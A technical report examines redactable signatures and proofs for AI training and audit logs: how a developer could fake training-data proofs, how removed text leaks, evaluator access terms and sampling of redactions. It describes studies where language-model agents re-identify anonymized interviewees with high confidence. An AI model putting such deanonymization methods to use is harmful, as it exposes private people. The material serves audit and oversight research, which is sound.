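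The developer can keep the choice of examples in each batch secret, which added 6.4% to the proving time. It can also prove that it stayed within quotas, such as a limit of 5% medical examples in each pass through the data. The auditor doesn't see the examples, and the quotas rely on tags that the developer attached, so a medical record tagged "general" would count as general.

The proof begins with the starting model and does not cover how that model was trained, so it would still be valid if the model had already learned from a customer's file.

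### Proof of a signed dataset without proof of training

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid the cost of proving every step. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model on the dataset and calculates ΔW, the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. It then uses the signed description to derive a list of numbers v for each layer of the model, and computes

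B = ΔW · v

This means multiplying each number in ΔW by the matching number in v and adding the results. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the authority's signature is genuine, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that B is correct. Another proof links these to a particular question and answer. Namazi and colleagues present the result as evidence that the model learned from the approved dataset.

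A valid proof doesn't show that the model was trained on the signed data. Suppose the hospital signs dataset X, but the developer fine-tunes the model on dataset Y. The developer still has the signature on X and can derive v from it. It computes ΔW from the model trained on Y, multiplies it by v, and gets a correct value of B. Every part of the proof is valid because none of the equations involves the training process.

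The security theorem doesn't rule this out. In Namazi and colleagues' definition, an attacker succeeds only by producing a valid proof for a description the authority never signed. Here the authority did sign the description. The proof therefore shows that the developer holds an approved dataset's description and signature, but not that the developer trained on that dataset.

Namazi and colleagues tested the system with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. They report inconsistent times for producing a proof. The time is 1.45 seconds both for 32 layers and one dataset and for 8 layers and three datasets, but 122 seconds in their comparison with other systems.

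### Attested hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the computer's owner can't read. An outsider can then check which program ran, even on a developer's own machine.

Akgül and colleagues ran their software for choosing batches in such an environment, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. The signature showed that the software was unmodified and had started with the declared settings. The training calculations ran outside the environment, so the zero-knowledge proof still had to cover them. Akgül and colleagues warn that this kind of hardware alone cannot establish which data a developer used.

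A trusted execution environment could do more to support a signed log if the protected program also hashed each batch as it entered training and signed the commitment C. The developer could not then substitute a cleaner list. Akgül and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would have to cover every route by which data could reach the model. The auditor would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. Namazi and colleagues point out that trusted execution environments are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

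### What a redacted training log could claim

Suppose each entry in a training log has a stub with the step number and a body that describes or contains the batch. The developer signs the log with Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, then removes some of the bodies. None of these papers combines its method with a redactable signature, but their designs imply the following.

| Method | What the log could claim | Can the auditor check it without the removed bodies? |
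|---|---|---|
| Auditor reruns random steps | The steps that the auditor reran used the listed data | No, the auditor needs the data for each step |
| Training Witnesses | The recorded steps produced the model, with little undeclared data | Yes, if the complete chain of fingerprints is available |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | All fine-tuning data came from the committed dataset | Yes |
| ZKPROV | The developer holds a dataset description that an authority signed | Yes |
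| Attested hardware | An approved program ran with the declared settings | Yes |

The signed log needs a link to this other evidence, or a developer could sign a log of one training run and present a valid proof about another. The header could include hashes of the initial and finished models, and either the dataset commitment or the last record in the chain of fingerprints. Auditors would reject any release without the header.

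Removing whole records from the hash chain in Liu and Sharma's system would break it, so the developer would have to publish the full chain and redact only the record bodies in a separate log. The chain already has signatures and holds a fingerprint for nearly every token, so saving a few hundred bytes on another signature would make no practical difference. The redactable signature would still be useful for information the fingerprints don't cover, such as where a batch came from, its licence and who approved its use.

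An auditor could also use the chain to search the withheld batches for a known text, such as the questions in a safety test. Anyone else with the chain could do the same to test guesses about what the developer removed.

If the auditor reruns the steps instead, the developer's choice of removals can undermine the sample. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, the developer withholds the data for 1,000 of them, and the auditor picks 100 steps at random. The auditor will be unable to rerun about 10 of these. If the developer used undeclared data only in the withheld steps, the other 90 will match. An evaluator with access to the full data could rerun the remaining 10 and sign the results. Liu and Sharma's system avoids the problem by checking steps during training, when all the data is available to the software.

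## What a release can reveal about the removed parts

A developer that withholds the body of entry 3 wants to be sure that readers of the release cannot work out what it contained. Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme guarantees that the signature will not help them do so, but readers can still learn about the missing text from the remaining entries and from other releases of the same log.

### What the signature hides

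Tezuka and Tanaka's privacy theorem covers a single release of a signed log. C and W in that release give no information about the removed entries, even to a recipient with unlimited computing power and even if a removed entry has only two possible values.

Suppose the developer removes entry 3 from the toy log {2, 3, 5} and releases 2 and 5 with C = 19 and W = 12. A reader suspects that the missing entry is either 3 or 4. Both are consistent with W, because the random number r could be 3 in the first case (3 × (7 − 3) = 12) or 4 in the second (4 × (7 − 4) = 12). The signer chose r at random, so the two answers are equally likely, even to a reader who knows the trapdoor.

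An unsalted hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If a log contained the hash of a customer's date of birth, an attacker with a laptop could try all roughly 36,500 dates in a century in less than a second. *RFC 9901*, a 2025 IETF standard for disclosing selected parts of a signed token, therefore salts each item and lists the salt's randomness among its security considerations.

### Three audiences for one log

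In the formal privacy game, the challenger makes a new signature for every release, so the attacker never sees two releases of the same signed log. An audit may well produce several releases of one log. Redaction leaves C unchanged, so anyone can see that two releases come from the same log and combine their contents. Tezuka and Tanaka acknowledge that an attacker can recover removed parts this way. They recommend their scheme for cases where the signer issues only one redacted version of each document.

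Suppose the developer of the six-entry log has three audiences:

| Audience | Bodies withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 3 | Customer data |
| Evaluator | 5 | Legal advice |
| Public | All except 4 | Both of these, and trade secrets |

The developer gave neither the regulator nor the evaluator the complete log, but the regulator has body 5 and the evaluator has body 3, so together they have all of it. If both releases leaked, the signatures would also prove that the text was genuine.

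To follow the one-release advice, the developer would have to give all three audiences the public version, which contains too little for a regulator. It could instead sign a separate copy of the log for each audience, using a new r each time. The copies would then have different commitments, so the auditors could not tell whether they had seen versions of the same log, and the developer could more easily present a split view.

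The advice is stricter than an audit needs. Tezuka and Tanaka use a definition of hiding from Fuchsbauer and colleagues that lets the attacker request witnesses for any number of subsets of one committed set. The commitment remains perfectly hiding as long as none of those subsets includes the entries meant to stay hidden. An entry that the developer withholds from everyone therefore stays hidden, however many releases there are.

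The releases together can reveal more than any one of them does alone. The developer can control this by nesting them, so that the evaluator sees everything the public sees and the regulator sees everything the evaluator sees. Pooling the releases then gives nobody more than the regulator already has. In the example, the developer would have to show body 3 to the regulator or withhold it from the evaluator.

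### Merging two releases

Two recipients can sometimes merge their signatures as well as their texts. If W₁ is the witness for entry s₁ alone and W₂ is the witness for entry s₂ alone, the witness for both is

W₁₂ = (W₁ − W₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

This works because W₁ is C divided by (a − s₁) and W₂ is C divided by (a − s₂). Subtracting W₂ from W₁ gives C · (s₁ − s₂) divided by (a − s₁)(a − s₂). The recipients know s₁ and s₂, so they can divide by (s₁ − s₂) without knowing *a*.

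In the toy log, the witness for entry 2 alone is 24 and the witness for entry 5 alone is 60. The formula gives (24 − 60) / (2 − 5) = 12, which is the witness the developer would compute for a release containing both entries.

The same formula works for larger releases if each contains exactly one entry that the other lacks. The regulator's and evaluator's releases meet this condition, so the regulator and evaluator could together produce a valid signature on the complete log. If the releases differ by more, merging them generally requires multiplying hidden numbers, which nobody knows how to do. The recipients can still present both releases side by side.

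Merging follows from Tezuka and Tanaka's formulas, and it doesn't contradict their unforgeability theorem, because the merged entries are all in the signed set. It would count as forgery under a stricter definition that Sanders calls strong unforgeability, which requires that someone who has seen only certain redacted versions can't produce a new one. The difference matters little for an audit, because two releases with the same C already prove that their entries belong to the same log.

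### Redacting a release again

The reverse operation, removing another entry, fails because it would require multiplying the hidden number in W by the hidden number *a*. In the real scheme, an evaluator who holds only the release of entries 2 and 5 cannot turn that release's witness (12 in the toy log) into the witness for entry 2 alone (24).

An evaluator might notice a customer's name in a release just before publishing it. To remove the name and keep a valid signature, the evaluator would have to ask the developer for a new witness. The developer would then learn what the evaluator planned to publish, and could delay or refuse.

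An evaluator who may see the whole log can avoid this by getting the original signature, including r, and making the releases independently. For an evaluator with partial access, the developer could supply a separate witness for each disclosed element, and the evaluator could use the merging formula to combine the witnesses for any selection. In the toy log, the separate witnesses for entries 2 and 3 are 24 and 30, which merge to (24 − 30) / (2 − 3) = 6, the correct witness for the pair.

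For a 1,000-entry log with a header, stubs and bodies, the separate witnesses would take up at most 96 kilobytes. Each published release would still have a 480-byte signature. Tezuka and Tanaka don't propose this arrangement, and it has no known implementation.

### Should readers know that something is missing?

Cryptographers have two further privacy properties for redactable signatures, transparency and unlinkability, and Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme has neither.

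A reader of a document signed with a transparent scheme can't tell whether anything was removed. Derler and colleagues prove that transparency implies privacy, but not the reverse. They argue that showing where text was removed defeats the purpose of protecting privacy. For example, a reader can learn a good deal from a gap under "psychiatric history" in a patient's file.

An auditor needs to see the gaps that redaction leaves. Tezuka and Tanaka point out that researchers have designed many schemes without transparency (the property of hiding whether anything was redacted) for situations where it is unwanted. Their own scheme gives an auditor little help, because a developer could run the redaction algorithm on every log it releases, including complete ones, making all its signatures look redacted. Auditors therefore have to rely on the header and stubs.

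Unlinkability means that nobody can trace a redacted signature back to the original. In Sanders's definition, the attacker supplies two signed messages that match in the parts to be disclosed, receives a redacted version of one, and has to guess which. This property is important for digital identity cards, because someone who proves their age in two shops may not want the shops to discover that they had the same customer.

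In Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, anyone can link two releases by comparing C. This helps in an audit because the auditor has to match C to the outside anchor, and two auditors can compare C to check that they are reading the same log. An unlinkable scheme would prevent this check. Derler and colleagues leave unlinkability out of their requirements because almost all real documents contain something that links them anyway, such as a reference number.

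### Clues in the rest of the log

The stubs in the six-entry log show a failed test at 09:11, a staff decision at 09:20 and the agent's shutdown at 09:31. A reader can guess, perhaps wrongly, that the withheld decision was to shut the agent down, and the signature doesn't prevent this guess.

The length of a removed passage can also reveal what it said. The signature is always 480 bytes, so it doesn't reveal the length, but a black bar on a page or a file size in a stub does. If the missing word is either "yes" or "no", the width of the bar may be enough to tell which. In a comment on the Schneier on Security blog post *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), the researcher Maxwell Bland described a study that recovered redacted text from its length and spacing. In a number of cases, a language model's guesses were good enough to find the true text and confirm it.

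Logs of AI agents can also reveal removed content by repeating it elsewhere. Many agents send the entire conversation so far to the model at every step. If the log records each request in full, the tool output in body 3 may appear again in every later request, and the developer has to find and remove every copy.

### Recovering missing words

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tests how well a computer can fill in masked names, dates and other details. The system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, which a small language model uses to guess each missing piece. The table shows how often the guess matched the original exactly.

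| Text | No other documents | General background documents | Also the originals of other masked texts | Also the original of this text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6% | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| Court rulings | 1% | 11% | 14% | 66% |
| Artificial clinical notes | 18% | 19% | 42% | 91% |

The high figures in the last column apply only when the attacker already has the unredacted text, for example because another release of the same log discloses the missing entry. The clinical notes result in the previous column is more worrying for a developer. Many patients had several notes, and access to the other notes more than doubled the attacker's success rate. An agent's logs from neighbouring days could help an attacker in the same way.

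Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) obtained a more reassuring result in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning*. They trained a small model to redact business, legal and medical documents, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reconstruct the missing text. It recovered fewer than 10% of the redacted tokens. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and it had only the redacted document to work from. The test also counted only exact matches, so a correct guess in different words was scored as a failure.

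### Identifying people without recovering the words

An attacker may not need the removed words to identify a speaker. Anthropic published transcripts of interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after telling participants in the general workforce group that it would not attribute their answers to them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave the scientists' transcripts to a language model with web search, which compared the projects described in them with published papers. Li identified the speaker in 6 of 24 transcripts that mentioned a specific project.

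Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm such matches, so Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a test with known answers. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed names and other direct identifiers, and told AI models to identify each person. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of them. Three models with openly available parameters identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

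When the six strongest set-ups reported high confidence in a name, the name was correct 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore run a model on thousands of transcripts and keep only the confident answers. These rates apply to people who have put a lot about themselves online, and would be lower for the general population.

### What careful redaction can achieve

Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 transcripts in which at least one model had identified the speaker. They used standard software to mask the remaining names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time.

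A small model trained on records of the attacks to find the revealing phrases worked better than the standard software. Removing the phrases it found cut 2.64% of the text and reduced the attacks' average success rate from 75% to 35%, compared with 62% for the standard software. A developer using a redactable signature could remove such phrases only if each was a separate element when the developer signed the log.

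People often disagree about which contextual details need removing. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants agreed with the benchmark's answers on 89.4% of mandatory redactions but only 47.7% of those that depended on context.

Rewriting a text hides more than masking words does. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well language models redact 514 essays and emails according to written policies, by checking which facts a reader could still infer. Masking removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73% to 85% of the others. The most thorough rewriting removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the others. A redactable signature rules out rewriting. Withholding whole bodies should still hide more than masking single words, but it would also remove more useful content.

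A developer also cannot withdraw a release when better models appear. On Wen and Li's 143 transcripts, before the extra protection, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42% of the speakers, while GPT-5.6 Terra, which came out 15 months later, identified 95%.

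## Checking that each removal was justified

In the six-entry log, the developer withheld body 3 as customer data and body 5 as legal advice. The signature would still verify if body 5 held an embarrassing email instead.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits redactions in some AI safety documents. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. They may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

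The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". Embarrassment is not a permitted ground. But the redaction rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the grounds, so the developer decides what is necessary and writes the description. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, but would first need a reason to suspect one. The rule also covers only documents published under the Act, which doesn't require developers to publish training or audit logs.

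The retention rule sets no method for proving that the text a developer kept is the text it redacted. Suppose the Attorney General asks in 2030 for the full version of a 2026 report. If the developer had signed that version with Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme and filed the commitment C with an outside anchor, the Attorney General could check the retained file against C. The developer would also have to keep the opening r for five years.

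Other governments have considered giving officials more access. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks, and the public may see a summary.

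### Who sees the full text today

Most outside checking of redactions depends on contracts between developers and evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore read the material and publish evidence and conclusions.

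METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, and it cut "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

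A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

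OpenAI has agreed terms with several evaluators. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required the company's communications and legal staff to approve the whole post. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

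The terms cover redactions in more detail than the June agreement did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and that Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

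Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learned from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

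| Assessment | Who sees the full text | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR and Anthropic | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR and OpenAI | Only what OpenAI approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI, starting December 2026 | Transluce, OpenAI and the board committee | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
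| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Apollo and OpenAI | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Evaluators sometimes review a developer's redactions to its own report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used an unredacted copy of the report and discussed the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument.

A developer can avoid this kind of review by leaving evidence out of the report altogether. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarized the results. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

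### What a signature would have added to METR's report

In METR's assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote the text and Anthropic asked for the redactions. This arrangement fits Tezuka and Tanaka's security model better than a developer's own log does, because the party that wants material removed doesn't hold the signing key.

METR could have divided its draft into numbered paragraphs, signed it and published C before Anthropic saw it. After Anthropic's review, METR would have removed the paragraphs in question and released the rest with a witness. Readers could then have checked that the remaining paragraphs were unchanged since before the review, and a header would have shown how many paragraphs were missing and where. METR would have had to describe the missing material in a separate document, because a redactor can't add text.

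If Anthropic gave the House of Commons committee a confidential copy, the committee could also check it with METR's original signature and the opening r. A copy with one paragraph missing would fail the check. If Anthropic agreed to show only some of the withheld paragraphs, anyone with the full text and r could compute a witness for them without METR's signing key.

None of this would show whether the redactions were justified. That depends on whether the evidence would help Anthropic's competitors and whether the public's interest in it matters more. The signature would also cover only METR's account of Anthropic's data, not the data itself. Descriptions of the missing paragraphs might not help much either. METR reports that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing sensitive information, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

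A missing passage can also change the meaning of what remains. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

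If Anthropic had signed the private version and redacted it, readers would have seen a gap near the public claim but would not have known that the missing words weakened it. A claim and its qualification therefore belong in the same element, as do a test score and its pass mark.

### Opening a random sample

METR read everything that Anthropic removed from its report, but an audit log may have hundreds of removals, and a developer may not want any outsider to read them all. The developer could instead let a trusted reader, such as an embedded evaluator or a regulator, open a random sample.

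Suppose a developer removes 400 bodies from a log and 20 of the removals are unjustified. If the reader opens 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are justified is

(340/400) × (339/399) × … × (321/381) ≈ 0.036

Each of the 20 fractions is the chance that one of the 20 unjustified removals is outside the sample, given that all the earlier ones are. The reader therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one unjustified removal. That chance falls quickly if there are fewer unjustified removals.

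| Unjustified removals among 400 | Chance that 60 openings find at least one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 55 |
| 10 | 81% | 103 |
| 5 | 56% | 180 |
| 1 | 15% | 380 |

If all 60 openings show justified removals, the reader can rule out 19 or more unjustified removals with 95% confidence, but can't rule out 18. A sample can therefore show that a developer doesn't routinely abuse redaction, but it could easily miss the most important entry.

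The redactable signature prevents the developer from replacing the sampled bodies with harmless text. The developer computes a new witness for the released elements together with the 60 bodies, and the reader checks it against the same C. One 480-byte signature covers the whole sample. The stubs should contain salted hashes, so the developer can't open a harmless second body instead.

The developer must not be able to predict or influence the sample. It should first publish the release, which fixes the list of removals. The reader can then choose the sample using a public random number generated later, such as a national lottery draw. Choosing the sample from a hash of C alone would not be safe, because the developer could try different values of r before signing until it got a sample it liked.

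The reader can use the stubs to decide which removed bodies to open. Suppose 30 of the 400 removed bodies come soon after a failed test. The reader could open all 30, then choose another 30 at random from the remaining 370. This is certain to find any unjustified removal that comes soon after a failed test. But if all 20 unjustified removals are elsewhere, the chance of finding at least one is 82%, down from 96% if all 60 were chosen at random.

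These figures assume that the reader recognises every unjustified removal they open. But the RedactionBench study found that people often disagree about redactions that depend on context. If the reader recognises each unjustified removal only half the time, 60 random openings have about an 80% chance of exposing at least one of the 20. The reader may also be too lenient if the developer chose or pays them.

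Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on evaluators' private judgement. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this, because it has no settled methods for measuring the risk, and that safety standards can't develop if the evidence stays hidden. Her argument is about evidence of risk, but it also applies to a sample of redactions. If the reader reports only that the removals were acceptable, others can't learn from the decision or dispute it. A better report would state the criteria and how many removals passed and failed on each ground.

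### Deciding in advance what may be removed

Sampling tests removals after the developer has made them. With Kissel's policy-based redactable signatures (2022, 2025), the signer can instead attach a policy that restricts removals in advance.

For a set of entries, the policy can be a monotone circuit, which combines conditions using AND and OR but not NOT. A policy for the six-entry log might be:

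header AND all six stubs AND body 4

Under this policy, the developer could remove the bodies of entries 3 and 5 but not the result of the failed test. Because the policy has no NOT, putting an entry back can never make a permitted release invalid. This means the policy can require the developer to disclose an entry, but not to keep one secret.

A developer could get much the same effect with Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme by signing a hash of the policy together with C. The auditor receives the policy with the release, checks its hash and applies the policy to the disclosed elements. The policy takes up extra space, but an auditor could download a standard policy once and use it for every log.

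The auditor could also apply such a rule without a signature, just as the auditor's software already rejects releases with missing stubs. Signing the policy shows which rule applied on 31 March, before either side knew which entries would matter. The developer then can't argue in June for an exception that covers an embarrassing entry.

The policy could also allow a body to be removed only if its stub is labeled with one of the grounds in California's law. The auditor's software would check that every missing body has such a label. But the software can't tell whether body 5 contains a trade secret, or whether removing it is necessary. A developer could label 950 of 1,000 bodies "trade secret" and withhold them all without breaking the policy. The stubs would still show how many bodies have that label, so an auditor could object to the number and open a sample of those bodies.

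Kissel's design lets the signer choose the policy on what can be removed. This makes sense when a hospital signs a patient's record and the patient decides what to show an employer, because the hospital can stop the patient from removing a warning that changes the meaning of a diagnosis. But an AI developer signing its own log would be setting limits on itself, so a regulator or standards body should write the policy and publish it before the logging period begins. Auditors would then reject any log signed with a different policy.

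### Proving that listed items are absent

An auditor may also suspect that a developer is using a legitimate ground for removal to hide something specific. For example, a developer might withhold the names of its training datasets as trade secrets, and the auditor might want to know whether they include any of 50 datasets that a court has ordered the developer not to use.

In 2022, *Improved Constructions of Anonymous Credentials from Structure-Preserving Signatures on Equivalence Classes*, by Connolly, Lafourcade and Perez Kempner, added a suitable proof to Fuchsbauer and colleagues' set commitment. This disjointness proof shows that a committed set S and a list L have no items in common, without revealing what is in S.

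The proof uses the log's polynomial f_S(X) and a matching one for the list, f_L(X). If the two sets have nothing in common, there are polynomials u(X) and v(X) such that

u(X) · f_S(X) + v(X) · f_L(X) = 1

The extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method based on repeated division, finds them quickly. If an item s is in both sets, no such polynomials exist, because at X = s the left side would be 0 and the right side would be 1.

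The developer picks a random number t and computes two group elements:

U = [(u(a) + t · f_L(a)) / r]₂ and V = [v(a) − t · f_S(a)]₁

The auditor computes [f_L(a)]₂ from the list and the commitment key, then checks that

e(C, U) + e(V, [f_L(a)]₂) = e([1]₁, [1]₂)

On the left, r cancels and the two terms containing t cancel each other, which leaves u(a) · f_S(a) + v(a) · f_L(a), which equals 1. The number t makes U random, and the equation then determines V, so the pair (U, V) reveals nothing about the log except that the listed items are absent.

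The toy log {2, 3, 5} again has a = 7, r = 3 and C = 19. If the auditor lists only the item 4, the developer evaluates f_S at X = 4 and gets (4 − 2)(4 − 3)(4 − 5) = −2. The developer can set u = 50, because 50 × (−2) = −100, which is 1 modulo 101. Solving the equation for v gives v(7) = 7. With t = 2, the developer gets U = 86 and V = 28. The auditor computes 19 × 86 + 28 × (7 − 4) = 1,718, which is 1 modulo 101, so the proof passes. If the auditor lists 3 instead, f_S is zero at X = 3, so no value of u works.

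Anyone who knows the trapdoor can fake the proof. If they know that a = 7, they can "prove" that 3 is absent with U = 1 and V = 46, since 19 × 1 + 46 × (7 − 3) = 203, which is also 1 modulo 101. The commitment key must therefore come from a public ceremony. A developer who could make a false proof without the trapdoor could also compute a hidden form of 1/(a − s) for an item s in both sets. A standard type of assumption about pairings rules this out.

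On BLS12-381, the proof takes 144 bytes regardless of the length of the log or the list. The commitment key needs one second-group element for each listed item, so even the short Ethereum key, with 64 powers in that group, would be enough for the 50 datasets. The developer can add a proof to a log it has already signed, because C stays the same. The formulas imply that this proof can be combined with Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, but there is no known implementation.

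### Why only exact matches count

A disjointness proof compares whole elements, so two items that differ by one character count as unrelated. The proof therefore can't show that a log never mentions a topic, or that no withheld entry describes a failed test in unexpected words.

Numbered entries make exact matches harder. If every element in a log begins with its entry number, an auditor looking for one sentence among 1,000 entries has to list it 1,000 times, once with each number. If the bodies also contain random salts, the auditor can't list the right elements.

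The developer would therefore need to sign extra elements that each contain only a standard identifier, such as a dataset's official reference number. The auditor could list the 50 forbidden reference numbers and ask for a proof that none of them is in the signed set. The developer could still produce this proof after using a forbidden dataset if it had left out the dataset's number or entered a different one.

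The auditor or a regulator should write the list, because a developer could choose items it knows are absent. They should keep it private until the developer has lodged C with an outside anchor. Otherwise, the developer could slightly change the spelling of any listed item before signing.

The lists can threaten privacy. If a log contains an element for each patient's reference number, someone could submit one number at a time. A valid proof would show that the patient is absent, and a refusal would suggest that the patient is present. The developer should accept lists only from readers it trusts with the answers, and could require long lists so that a refusal doesn't point to a single item.

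## Constant-size signatures compared with hash trees and other schemes

A developer can make a signed log redactable with an ordinary hash function and signature. Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme needs a long commitment key and a public ceremony to create it, and has no known implementation. The scheme is therefore worth choosing only if it does something for auditors that simpler methods can't.

### Signed lists of salted hashes

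In the simplest method, the signer picks a random salt for each entry, computes H(salt ‖ entry), and signs the ordered list of hashes. To remove entry 417 from a 1,000-entry log, the redactor replaces the entry and its salt with the entry's hash. The auditor hashes the other 999 entries with their salts, puts the supplied hash in position 417, and checks the signature on the completed list.

The list has a fixed length and each position holds one hash, so the auditor can count the missing entries, see where they were and rule out a second version of entry 4. An evaluator who receives a release can redact it further by replacing more entries with their hashes. The scheme has no trapdoor, so it doesn't need a setup ceremony.

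SD-JWT, the credential format that the IETF published as RFC 9901, works this way. A digital identity card might contain hashes of the holder's name, address and date of birth, and the holder can reveal only the date of birth. Issuers may add decoy hashes that match no item, to hide how many items the card contains. Auditors would have to forbid decoys in a log or require the signer to state the true total.

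A release must include one 32-byte hash for each removed entry and one salt, typically 16 bytes, for each disclosed entry. This overhead is small when few entries are removed, but a developer who discloses ten entries from a million has to send 999,990 hashes with them.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining the entries' hashes into one. The signer hashes them together in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, is left, and signs it. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the redactor supplies the neighbouring hash at each of the tree's 20 levels, 640 bytes in total. The auditor uses these hashes to recompute the root.

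One hash can also stand for a whole missing branch. If the developer removes 10,000 consecutive entries, fewer than 30 hashes replace them all.

The international standard for redactable signatures, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Redaction of authentic data* (2024), begins with a construction of this kind. The signer signs the root together with a random tag for the document and the number of entries, so the auditor learns the total without a separate header. The standard lists unforgeability, privacy and detectable redactions among the construction's properties, and credits the design to Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng's 2001 paper.

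The standard's redaction procedure replaces each removed entry with its own hash, even when a whole branch is removed. A developer that followed it exactly would send about 32 megabytes of hashes to disclose ten entries from a million. Sending one hash per removed branch produces the same root hash, so the original signature would still be valid, but the auditor's software would have to accept the shorter format.

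### Accumulators and other short signatures

The scheme by Derler and colleagues signs a cryptographic accumulator (a short value that stands for the whole set) and includes a proof of membership for each entry. According to Tezuka and Tanaka's comparison, a signature on a set of ℓ entries contains ℓ + 2 RSA numbers. At 384 bytes per number, a common RSA size today, a signature on a million entries takes up 384 megabytes. A version that preserves the order of the entries needs about ℓ²/2 numbers, or 192 terabytes for a million entries. Both versions hide removals, so the developer would have to add a header and stubs.

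The second mechanism in the ISO/IEC standard produces constant-size signatures. The signer signs each entry with a different RSA exponent and multiplies the results into one number. The signature consists of this number, the total number of entries and a random tag, and is a little over 400 bytes. Each entry's hash covers its position and the total, so the auditor can see which entries are missing. As in Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, a recipient can't redact a release further.

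This looks better than Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, but verification is slow. No two exponents can share a factor, so the product of a million of them is at least 22 million bits long. The published verification procedure raises the hash of every disclosed entry to a power of about that length.

Redaction changes the RSA number, which is a more serious problem for an audit because an auditor who stored the original signature in March can't link it to the redacted one in June. The developer could alter an entry, reuse the tag and the total, and compute a new signature that looks like a redaction of the March log. In Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, redaction leaves C unchanged, so the auditor can compare it with an outside anchor.

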